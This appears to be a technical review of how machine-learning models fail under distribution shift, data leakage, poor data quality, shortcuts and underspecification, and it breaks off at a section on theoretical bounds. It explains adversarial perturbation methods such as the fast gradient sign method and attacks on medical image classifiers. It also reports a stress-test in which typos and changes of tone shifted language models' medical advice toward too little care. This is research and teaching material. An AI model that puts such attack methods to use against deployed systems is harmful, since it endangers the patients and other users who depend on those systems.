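# Robustness of machine learning to distribution shift and poor data in health, agriculture, forestry and climate

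## What do distribution shift and poor data quality mean?

Machine learning builds predictive models from examples rather than from hand-written rules. In supervised learning, its most common form, each example pairs an input with the outcome the model should predict, such as a chest X-ray with a diagnosis, a photograph of a wheat field with the positions of the ears, a laser scan with a tree species, or this morning's pressure and humidity with the afternoon's rainfall. Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Robustness is the degree to which the model maintains its performance when the distribution shifts or its inputs are disturbed. Both matter in health care, agriculture, forestry and climate science because developers typically have data from a few hospitals, farms, forest plots or years, and users apply the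 model to others.

### Fitting a model to a sample

Let x stand for the input, y for the outcome and θ for the adjustable numbers inside the model, of which a neural network may have millions. A loss function L(x, y; θ) measures how wrong the model's prediction is for a single case. Holzinger (2021), in *The Next Frontier*, states the goal of training in its standard form: find the θ with the smallest expected loss,

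E[L(x, y; θ)], for (x, y) from D,

where D is the distribution of all possible cases, each with its probability. Nobody can compute this average, because nobody has all of D. The training algorithm therefore minimises the average over the n cases in hand:

(1/n) · [L(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + L(xₙ, yₙ; θ)].

A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training cases, so developers set some cases aside as a test set and compute the average again on those cases. They treat the result as a forecast of how well the model will perform in use.

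That step assumes that the data are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every case, whether in the training set, the test set or next year's workload, comes from the same D. "Independent" means that knowing one case gives no information about the others. If the cases are identically distributed, the sample average has the average over D as its expected value. If they are also independent, it converges to that value as n grows, with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Holzinger remarks that real data rarely satisfy the definition, and the two conditions fail in different ways.

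### Cases that are not independent

Repeated measurements of one patient are not independent. An MRI scan of the head is a stack of two-dimensional slices, so a research group with a few dozen patients can turn their scans into a large collection of images. For *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, researchers trained three neural networks to tell patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, once with all of a person's slices in either the training or the test data, and once with the slices split between the two at random. Splitting the slices at random raised the average test accuracy by 40 to 55% on the smaller datasets and by 25 to 45% on the larger ones. The researchers also replaced the diagnoses with random labels, so that there was nothing to learn. The networks still reached 95% accuracy when the slices were split at random, compared with 50%,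 the level expected by chance, when the data were split by person. The likely explanation is that slices of one brain are so similar that a network can recognise the person and repeat the label it saw in training.

The same thing happens with recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, a network that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from short EEG segments reached 99.8% on its test set when segments from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. It is hard to say how many published results have this flaw. In the review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, around 31% of the studies used slices or patches of images, and few of those that fed them to neural networks reported whether they had kept each participant's data on one side of the split.

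Slices from the same patient tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent slices. If each patient contributes m slices, and a measurement has correlation ρ between any two slices of the same patient, the variance of its average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for the same number of independent slices. With 50 patients, 20 slices each and a correlation of 0.9, this factor is 18.1, so the 1,000 images estimate the average about as precisely as 55 independent ones would, which is only slightly more than the number of patients.

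Neighbouring pixels on a map are correlated, as are slices of one brain. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between the number of labelled pixels and the amount of independent information in them. The standard bounds on the gap between a model's training and test error do not apply, because they assume i.i.d. samples. The paper offers a bound that depends explicitly on the distance over which pixels remain correlated. Mapmakers respond to the problem by separating training and test areas in space. To map the hazard from leached metals, *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard* (2026) divided each site into blocks of 640 by 640 metres, assigned whole blocks to training, validation or testing, and discarded training pixels within 160 metres of a validation or test block.

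Testing a model close to its training locations does not always inflate its measured performance. *Fields of The World* (2024) presents a collection of satellite images for tracing the boundaries of farm fields. It compared test patches that border training patches with test patches that have no training neighbour, and found no significant difference in performance in any country. However, the patches without a training neighbour sat in the middle of blocks only three patches wide, so if places resemble each other over longer distances than that, both groups would have benefited.

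### Cases from a different distribution

The other half of the assumption fails when a model moves. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten test problems with realistic shifts, describe this with a mixture. Each site d (a hospital, a camera, a region in a given year) has its own distribution P_d. The training data come from a weighted sum of these, and the data in use come from a sum with other weights:

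P_train = Σ q_d · P_d and P_test = Σ q′_d · P_d.

If a site has weight zero in training, a model used there has not been trained on any data from that site. Even if every site appeared in training, performance can still drop when the proportions differ in use, because a group that was rare in training may be common in use.

Four datasets show how training and test data can differ. One is for detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, with separate hospitals for training and testing; earlier work suggests that slide staining is the main source of variation. Another contains photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, where the light, colour, camera angle, vegetation and animals vary from one camera to the next. A third contains images of wheat, with training images from five countries and test images from others. The fourth contains satellite images for classifying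 land use, with training data from before 2013 and test data from 2016 onwards.

Even a model used in only one place can face a shift, because data change over time. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, a study of intensive-care records, lists new clinical protocols and the seasons among the causes. The choice of cases can also introduce a shift before any model exists. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the example of skin cancer. Doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses misrepresents the pigmented spots that people ordinarily have.

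### Covariate, label and concept shift

Which remedy has a chance depends on what exactly has changed. Let p(x, y) be the probability of meeting input x together with outcome y. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

Here p(x) describes how common each input is, and p(y | x) how probable each outcome is given the input, which is what a predictive model estimates. In the second version, p(y) describes how common each outcome is, and p(x | y) how common each input is for a given outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses these factors to define the three usual kinds of shift.

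In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a hypothetical blood glucose monitor trained on obese younger men but used by older men of normal weight. Diabetes may be equally common in both groups, but the device receives very different measurements. In climate science, a rainfall model applied to a later, warmer decade would receive more hot days as input, while the physics connecting the state of the air to rain would stay the same.

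In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a drone survey looks for trees with bark beetles, and an outbreak raises the share of infested trees from one in a hundred to one in ten. Infested crowns still look the same as they did before the outbreak.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). If farmers switch to a new wheat variety, the same rain and fertiliser produce a different harvest, so a yield model fitted to the old variety makes wrong predictions even for inputs that were common in its training data. The strict definition also requires p(x) to stay fixed, which rarely happens in practice. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* counts the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of concept shift because it disrupted models of hospital occupancy. But the pandemic also changed the inputs, because people with mild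 illness stayed away and high-risk patients filled the wards.

Covariate shift is the mildest of the three in theory, because if p(y | x) is the same everywhere, a model that has captured it in one place is valid in another. Castro and colleagues add that the model must be flexible enough to represent the true relation, and that the training data must cover the range of inputs that occur in use. A temperature above any on record violates the second condition. Some researchers doubt that pure covariate shift is common. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement that p(y | x) stays fixed, because an unmeasured factor that influences both patients' characteristics and their outcomes will change the two together.

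Label shift is less innocent than it sounds, because it alters p(y | x) as well. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x),

so a discoloured crown is more likely to mean beetles during an outbreak than in a quiet year. The same event can thus count as label shift under one factorisation and as a change in the relation from input to outcome under the other. Castro and colleagues settle the choice by asking which of the two variables causes the other. Their test is whether the outcome on record would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A laboratory diagnosis of melanoma would not have been; the disease causes the appearance, and p(x | y) is the natural thing to hold fixed. A tumour outline that a doctor draws over a scan would have been, so the image causes the outcome, and p(y | x) is the better candidate.

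Several shifts can also occur at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies the case in which the ratio of the new distribution to the old one is a product h(x) · g(y). Any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form, and either shift alone is the special case in which one factor equals 1. This form describes a new scanner poorly, because the patients and their diseases stay the same and only the images change. For this case, Castro and colleagues add a third variable, the patient's true anatomy, and define acquisition shift as a change in how anatomy maps to the image.

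### Poor data quality

Data quality concerns the gap between a recorded value and the thing it stands for. Measurement noise is random error in the recorded values. Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2022) mention in *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI* that tree canopies absorb satellite-navigation signals, causing position errors of 50 metres and more. They also describe sensor faults, noting that outdoor equipment works in harsh and variable conditions and that errors can arise when data are collected, transferred or stored.

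Values may also be missing, and the reason matters. They are usually classified as missing completely at random if their absence is unrelated to any variable of interest, missing at random if it depends only on observed variables, and missing not at random if it depends on the missing values themselves. For example, if a weather station freezes and stops recording in the hardest frosts, those temperatures are missing not at random, and the station's average temperature will be too high. Labels can also be wrong or inconsistent. Holzinger notes that doctors cannot always define the true diagnosis precisely, and hospitals may grade the same image on different scales.

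Holzinger's 2021 article equates low data quality with a lack of i.i.d. data. It warns that small perturbations of the input can overturn a model's output, and calls this important in virtually all critical domains, where researchers face "low data quality, i.e." a lack of the i.i.d. data that their methods presuppose. The abstract of *Explainability and robustness*, a NeurIPS workshop talk from the same year, repeats the statement almost word for word. The 2022 article on farms and forests is more careful. It says that the large amounts of farm data do not meet i.i.d. requirements, and lists data quality separately, next to privacy and security. *Information fusion as an integrative cross-cutting enabler* (Holzinger, Dehmer and colleagues, 2022) likewise asks for medical methods that work on more than i.i.d. data and, as a separate requirement, cope with imprecise, missing and incorrect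 information.

The general observation is sound, but the "i.e." wrongly equates the two problems, since either can occur without the other. If every thermometer in a network has a random error of half a degree, with the same distribution in all places and years, the errors limit the accuracy of any model that uses the readings, but they don't make the data less i.i.d. Because the test set contains the same noise, the test result is still a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on new readings from the network. Conversely, if a hospital has flawless scans and a confirmed diagnosis for every patient, a model trained on its data will still be applied to a shifted distribution in a town where the patients are twenty years older.

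Distribution shift and poor data quality overlap when the errors themselves vary. A sensor that drifts out of adjustment, or one clinic with careless coding, produces both. The two still need different remedies, because cleaning the records will not supply the missing older patients, and data from the new town will not repair a faulty thermometer. One could defend Holzinger's phrase by taking "quality" to mean fitness for standard statistical methods, but that reading hides this difference. Sensitivity to small perturbations is a separate problem. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly in a direction computed to make the model err, and it can succeed even when the original data are clean and come from the training distribution.

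### Measuring performance under shift

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can be high even when a model gets most cases of rare classes wrong. *Tree Species Classification using Machine Learning and 3D Tomographic SAR* (2024), a radar study in Northern Europe, reports a model with 77% accuracy but only 26% balanced accuracy, which gives each species equal weight. For yes-or-no questions, researchers therefore report several measures. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the model labels positive, and specificity is the share of actual negatives that it labels negative. The positive predictive value is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Many models produce a score rather than a yes or no. For these, the AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration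 is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a weather model is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

A shift affects these measures differently. For example, a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% might be used first in a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, and then in a screening programme, where 2% do. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each place.

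| | Clinic (20% ill) | Screening (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (90% of the ill) | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of the healthy) | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 16% |

The model is the same in both places, but about two alarms in three are right in the clinic and about one in six in the screening programme. Healthy people now outnumber ill people by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. Accuracy does not show this difference, because it is 90% in both places. Neither does the AUROC, which compares ill people with healthy people regardless of how many there are of each. Calibration does get worse. If the model attached a probability of 69% to its alarms, that was correct in the clinic but is more than four times too high in the screening programme.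 Users who know the new prevalence can correct the probabilities.

The example is pure label shift, in which p(x | y), and hence sensitivity and specificity, stay constant. Screening may also find the disease at an earlier stage, when it is harder to see. Castro and colleagues call such a change in how a disease appears manifestation shift. Sensitivity could then fall as well, and adjusting for prevalence would not restore it.

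## Why can a small change in the input change the output completely?

A model can misclassify an input that differs only slightly from one it classifies correctly. Such a small change to an input is called a perturbation. It may be random, like sensor noise, natural, like a typing error, or deliberately chosen to make the model err. A perturbation computed for this purpose can do far more damage than a random one of the same size, and simple arithmetic explains most of the difference.

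### How small changes add up

Consider a model that sorts grey images of 100 by 100 pixels into two classes. Each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the model computes a linear score,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 10,000.

A positive score means class A and a negative score class B. Suppose half the weights are +0.01 and the other half −0.01.

An attacker who knows the weights and can change each pixel by 0.01 can brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken the rest. If each weight is 0.01 in size, every pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and 10,000 pixels add 1.0. This raises an image's score from −0.5 to +0.5 and puts it in the other class, although no pixel changes by more than 1% of its range.

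If a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes brighter or darker by 0.01, each pixel still contributes 0.0001, but with a random sign, so the contributions mostly cancel. The expected change in the score is zero. The variances of the independent contributions add up to 10,000 × 0.0001² = 0.0001, so the score typically shifts by the square root of that, 0.01. The image's score therefore stays very close to −0.5.

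If an image has n pixels, each weight has size m and each pixel changes by ε, the worst perturbation shifts the score by εmn, while a random one typically shifts it by εm√n. The worst shift is therefore √n times the typical random one, or 100 times in this example. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it is almost 390 times.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the worst-case half of this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. They tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read the digits after this change, even though 0.25 is not a small step, because the original pixels are nearly all black or white.

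The argument depends on the right answer staying the same when the input changes slightly. That assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a digit or a mole, but less so for the atmosphere, where small differences grow. Some machine-learned weather models have the opposite fault and react too little to small differences.

### The same step for a neural network

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but it has a gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, is a list of numbers g₁ to gₙ, one per pixel, that give the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. For a small perturbation η,

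L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ.

The added part is a linear score with the gradient in place of the weights. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest increase therefore comes from moving each one by ε in the direction of its own sign:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y; θ)).

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes the gradient with respect to x. The attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss, whereas training changes θ to lower it. Holzinger's version of the formula omits the factor ε on the right-hand side and, taken literally, would change every pixel by 1, its entire range.

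With a step of ε = 0.25, the method made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong classifications. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a step of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87%. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the network's classification of one photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection, with a step of only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store.

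They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and apply a different linear function in each. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. The researchers found that they do not, and that networks behave less linearly along the gradient sign direction than along a random one. This refutes the strict version but does not rule out a looser one, in which the slope changes from region to region while pointing roughly the same way, so that the small contributions still add up.

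### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the looser version indirectly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They asked how close the nearest error should be, given how often a model fails on images with random noise.

For a linear model the answer is exact. The boundary between the two classes is a plane, and all the errors lie behind it, at some distance d from the original image. (Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.) Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the plane can carry the image across, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate under noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard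 normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose a model errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy is σ√n away, because the noise in each of the image's n values adds to the distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

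The noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the original image, and the plane cuts off the 1% of them that the model gets wrong. On a three-dimensional sphere, a plane that cuts off 1% of the surface is 98% of the radius away from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so the plane is only about 4% of the radius away from the centre.

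Ford and colleagues then measured both quantities for neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies produced errors, and searched for the nearest error by taking many small gradient steps. They plotted medians for groups of 50 images, and most fell close to the line for a linear model. The network that deviated most had errors further away than the line predicts. It had undergone adversarial training, which includes computed perturbations in the training data.

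Individual images follow the formula less closely. For a photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, but the search found one at 0.189. When the researchers allowed any wrong class, the search found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A search can miss closer errors, so the measured distances are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error.

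Ford and colleagues add a theorem that does not assume linearity. If a model errs on a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, the errors are farthest away when the boundary is linear. To raise this limit to 1.0 with σ = 0.1, a model would have to err on fewer than one noisy copy in 10²³. The theorem covers only images that are already noisy. For clean images, the evidence is the measured agreement with the line.

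### Features that predict well and break easily

Training can produce a model that depends on thousands of faint signals because together they can classify images very accurately. In the linear example, suppose the pixels with positive weights are on average 0.005 brighter than mid-grey in images of class A and those with negative weights are 0.005 darker, with the reverse in class B. Each pixel also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 20 times the difference, so a person would see only grey speckle. Yet the model's score averages +0.5 for class A and −0.5 for class B, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it misclassifies only about three images in ten million. A developer who judges models by their test accuracy would have good reason to keep this one, even though an attacker could reverse nearly all of its answers by changing each pixel by 0.01.

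Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real images contain many such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With the two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

so that it tends to agree with the class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation of each input. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. The score in the example has a value of 0.98 on the first measure and −0.98 after the attack.

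They supported the claim with two experiments. In the first, they used a robust network, which resists small perturbations, to rebuild the training images. For each image, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer gave almost the same values as for the original. The rebuilt images kept the features that the robust network uses, while other features were no longer correlated with the label. An ordinary network trained on these images had good accuracy on the original test images, both with and without an attack. When they rebuilt the images using a non-robust network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

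In the second, more surprising experiment, the researchers perturbed images slightly until an existing network misclassified them, then labelled them with the wrong class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these images classified the original, unaltered test images with good accuracy. It could not have learned this from visible shapes, because those disagreed with the labels. The perturbations must therefore have added patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats and help to identify them.

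This account also explains why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same brittle features. Goodfellow and colleagues had taken a harsher view, comparing such models to a Potemkin village that looks convincing only on natural data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the models have learned something true about the data that people do not see or use. They concede that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite another researcher who constructed some that do not exploit useful features.

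### The altered photograph of a mole

The best-known medical example is in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). A network classified a photograph of a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern to the photograph, the network classified the mole as malignant with 100% confidence, although the two photographs look identical.

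The pattern added to the photograph covered the whole image, changed every pixel by only a tiny amount, and came from an optimisation that searched for the greatest effect on the network. Finlayson and colleagues stress that it had a "near-zero probability of occurring by chance". Holzinger reproduces the example but wrongly describes the disturbance as "salt-and-pepper noise" affecting just a few pixels. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly scattered pixels black or white. Attacks on a handful of pixels do exist, but they too select the pixels by computation. The lesion was a benign naevus, and Holzinger's phrase "benign melanoma" is a contradiction, because melanoma is by definition a cancer.

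If random specks could make a network classify a benign mole as cancer, a dusty lens would be dangerous. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier report of the experiments, compares computed changes with an uncomputed one. Perturbations computed from the attacked network reduced its accuracy to 0% on photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays and images of the retina. Without access to the network, attackers still reduced accuracy on the skin photographs to 37.9%. Pasting in a visible, uncomputed patch from the training image that the network classified most strongly resulted in 67.5% accuracy, while a computed patch reduced accuracy to 0%.

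### Does the effect need non-i.i.d. data?

It does not. In the grey-speckle example the training and test images are i.i.d., and the attack still succeeds. The experiments on digits and photographs likewise started from standard test images. Training minimises the expected loss E[L(x, y; θ)], whereas resistance to attack depends on a different average, which Holzinger also gives:

E[max L(x + δ, y; θ)], with the maximum over all permitted perturbations δ.

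Standard risk and adversarial risk are both averages of a model's loss over the same distribution D. Adversarial risk replaces each case with the nearby input on which the model does worst. Such inputs are so rare in D that they hardly affect standard risk. Collecting more i.i.d. data gives a better estimate of standard risk but does not measure adversarial risk.

Distribution shift and computed perturbations can both move inputs to places where the training data put no constraint on the model. Suppose two thermometers always agreed in the training data, and a linear model uses both. Only the sum of their two weights then affects the training loss. Models with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 5 and −4 therefore fit equally well, and no test on the original data can distinguish them. If the second thermometer later reads one degree too high, the first model's score rises by 0.5, the second's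 doesn't change, and the third's falls by 4.

Unlike random noise, natural shifts also have a direction. For example, stronger lighting brightens all pixels together. If half the weights are positive and half are negative, all of the same size, the effects cancel. But with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative weights, brightening every pixel by 0.01 shifts the score by 0.1. This is ten times the typical effect of random changes and a tenth of the worst case.

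The distance to the nearest error is a poor guide to everyday reliability, because that error may lie in a direction that no sensor fault ever takes. Another prediction may have its nearest error further away but be less reliable, because a common fault leads to it. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, propose to model the disturbances that can really occur for each input, draw many samples of them, and count how often the prediction changes. They illustrate the method with several small datasets, including one for predicting fog at an airport, but it needs too many samples for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. Their objection to relying on distance is compatible with the formula of Ford and colleagues, which assumes noise of equal strength in all directions.

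Some harmful changes occur without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested a network that had been trained on noisy images but not on compressed ones. Its accuracy was 57% on ImageNet photographs with heavy random noise. On the published version of the same test, whose images had also been JPEG-compressed, its accuracy was 10%, although people can hardly see the difference.

### Typing errors and tone in messages to medical language models

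People can write the same facts in many ways. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied how such differences affect the advice of large language models, which generate text in response to a written request. They altered patients' questions from a collection of cancer cases and a collection of medical forum posts in nine ways. They used simple rules to insert typing errors, extra white space or exclamation marks, or to change all the letters to lower or upper case. They used a language model to swap or remove the patient's gender, excluding conditions for which gender matters, and to rewrite messages in a more uncertain or more colourful tone.

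Four models then answered each message: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model for medical use. The researchers recorded whether each answer said the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. Language models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers also asked repeatedly about the unaltered messages and subtracted that background variation. The table shows the remaining variation, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

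| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The last column covers only the messages for which a doctor's answer was available, so its values can exceed those in the column before it. The 1.0 for typing errors is not statistically significant. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but the errors shifted towards recommending too little care, which an average over all errors does not show.

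The colourful rewrites had the largest effect but are the weakest evidence, because a language model wrote them and may have altered the content along with the tone. They made the cancer messages about 15% longer on average. Typing errors, spaces, exclamation marks and capitals, which add no medical information, still changed the advice in 5.4 to 7.0% of cases beyond the background. The results for all nine alterations also depend on the smaller Llama model, which extracted the recommendations from the answers and could itself be sensitive to wording, although the researchers checked its work by hand.

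In a further test, the four models had to diagnose 1,333 written cases, and seven of the alterations reduced accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the models received the case as a single text and by 7.6 in a conversation over several turns, which does not support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. The larger effect is more likely due to the change of task from triage to diagnosis, or to the different collection of cases. All four models are more than two years old, and newer ones may respond differently.

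The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to manage at home, but in the paper that range is how often the advice changed in either direction. The shift towards managing at home was about 5%. The article also mentions follow-up work in which the same kinds of alteration did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides 800 clinical contexts for such comparisons, varying in gender, style and format.

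## Why do models pass their tests and then fail elsewhere?

A standard test estimates how well a model will perform on new cases from the same distribution as its training data. Developers use the result to choose between models and to predict how well the chosen one will work in use. Both the choice and the prediction can be wrong at a new site, even if nobody tampers with the inputs.

### Shortcuts

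A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not in general. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease on X-rays. The disease leaves a visible sign, which agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of cases. The images also carry a mark from the scanner. Doctors at this hospital send patients they already suspect have the disease to one scanner, so its mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. At a new hospital, patients go to whichever scanner is free, so the mark agrees with the diagnosis in only 50% of cases, while the sign still agrees in 85%. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients at each hospital, assuming that half of them are ill and that the mark and the sign err independently.

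| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and sign both right | 8,075 | 4,250 |
| Only the mark right | 1,425 | 750 |
| Only the sign right | 425 | 4,250 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 750 |
| Accuracy of a model that follows the mark | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a model that follows the sign | 85% | 85% |

A developer who compares the two models on held-out patients from the training hospital will choose the one that relies on the mark, even though that model does no better than chance at the new hospital. Testing on more patients from the training hospital would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

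A model that uses both features has the same problem. The mark multiplies the odds of disease by 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the sign by 0.85/0.15 = 5.7, so the model's yes-or-no answer always follows the mark. The sign changes only the model's confidence, which is 99% when the two features agree and 77% when they disagree. These probabilities are correct at the training hospital. At the new one, the features disagree in half of all cases, and the model is right in only 15% of those. Overall, it is right 50% of the time there, with an average confidence of 88%.

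This is concept shift as defined earlier, because the input includes the mark and p(y | x) has changed. Piratla (2023) uses the same reasoning in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* to explain why models fail under what researchers take to be covariate shift. The relationship between input and outcome may be stable for only some of the features. Others correlate with the outcome by coincidence at the training sites, and a model fitted to limited, biased data comes to depend on them too.

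*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a real case from earlier work, in which a neural network for detecting skin cancer relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have based their suspicion on information missing from the photograph, so a model would have to use the ink to get the best possible test score. But a model meant to help doctors decide which lesions are suspicious would be given photographs taken before anyone had marked the skin.

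### Underspecification

In the X-ray example, the wrong model scores higher on the standard test. Models can also score equally well on the test and then perform differently elsewhere. If the sign agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of cases at both hospitals, both models would score 95% on the standard test, but at the new hospital one would score 95% and the other 50%. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Which model it produces may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. The two thermometers described above, which always agreed in training, are a small example of underspecification.

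Their experiment on acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every six hours, a network estimated each hospital patient's risk of kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The researchers trained 15 networks, using three designs with five random seeds each. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value over all alarm thresholds. The networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100.

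A model may use the time of a blood test as a shortcut. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Hospitals take most routine samples in the early morning, while patients who need closer monitoring may have more taken later. The rate of kidney injury was 6.2% for creatinine samples taken between midnight and 6 a.m. and 9.2% for those taken after 6 p.m., although the overall rate hardly varied over the day. This pattern depends on staffing and ward routines, which differ between hospitals. The researchers therefore altered the test records by shifting all the times and removing blood results outside a basic panel.

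The gap between the best and worst of the 15 networks was 1.14 to 1.22 points on the original records, depending on the time of day, and 1.64 to 1.96 points after both changes. Some of this spread comes from differences among the three designs. For predictions between midnight and 6 a.m., the spread among networks that differed only in their seed rose from 0.21 to 0.53 points in one design and from 0.42 to 0.85 in another, but fell from 0.57 to 0.45 in the third.

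The networks differed more clearly in their individual decisions than in their scores. The researchers compared two networks with the same design but different random seeds on early-morning samples moved to the afternoon and reduced to the basic panel. One network withdrew 1,400 warnings and the other 1,206, but only 423 warnings were in both groups. These numbers are small next to the roughly 333,000 creatinine samples from those hours, but for patients whose warning only one network withdrew, the seed determined whether a change in hospital routine would cancel it.

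A network trained without the time of day scored 36.8 on the usual test, so a good score did not require this feature. But D'Amour and colleagues could still recover the time of day from the network's internal values with 85% accuracy, because other features contain information about it.

In a similar experiment, ten networks for diabetic eye disease differed only in their random seed. Their AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had almost the same calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

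### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known bound on the error at a new site in 2010. It applies to yes-or-no predictions by any model h from a chosen class of models:

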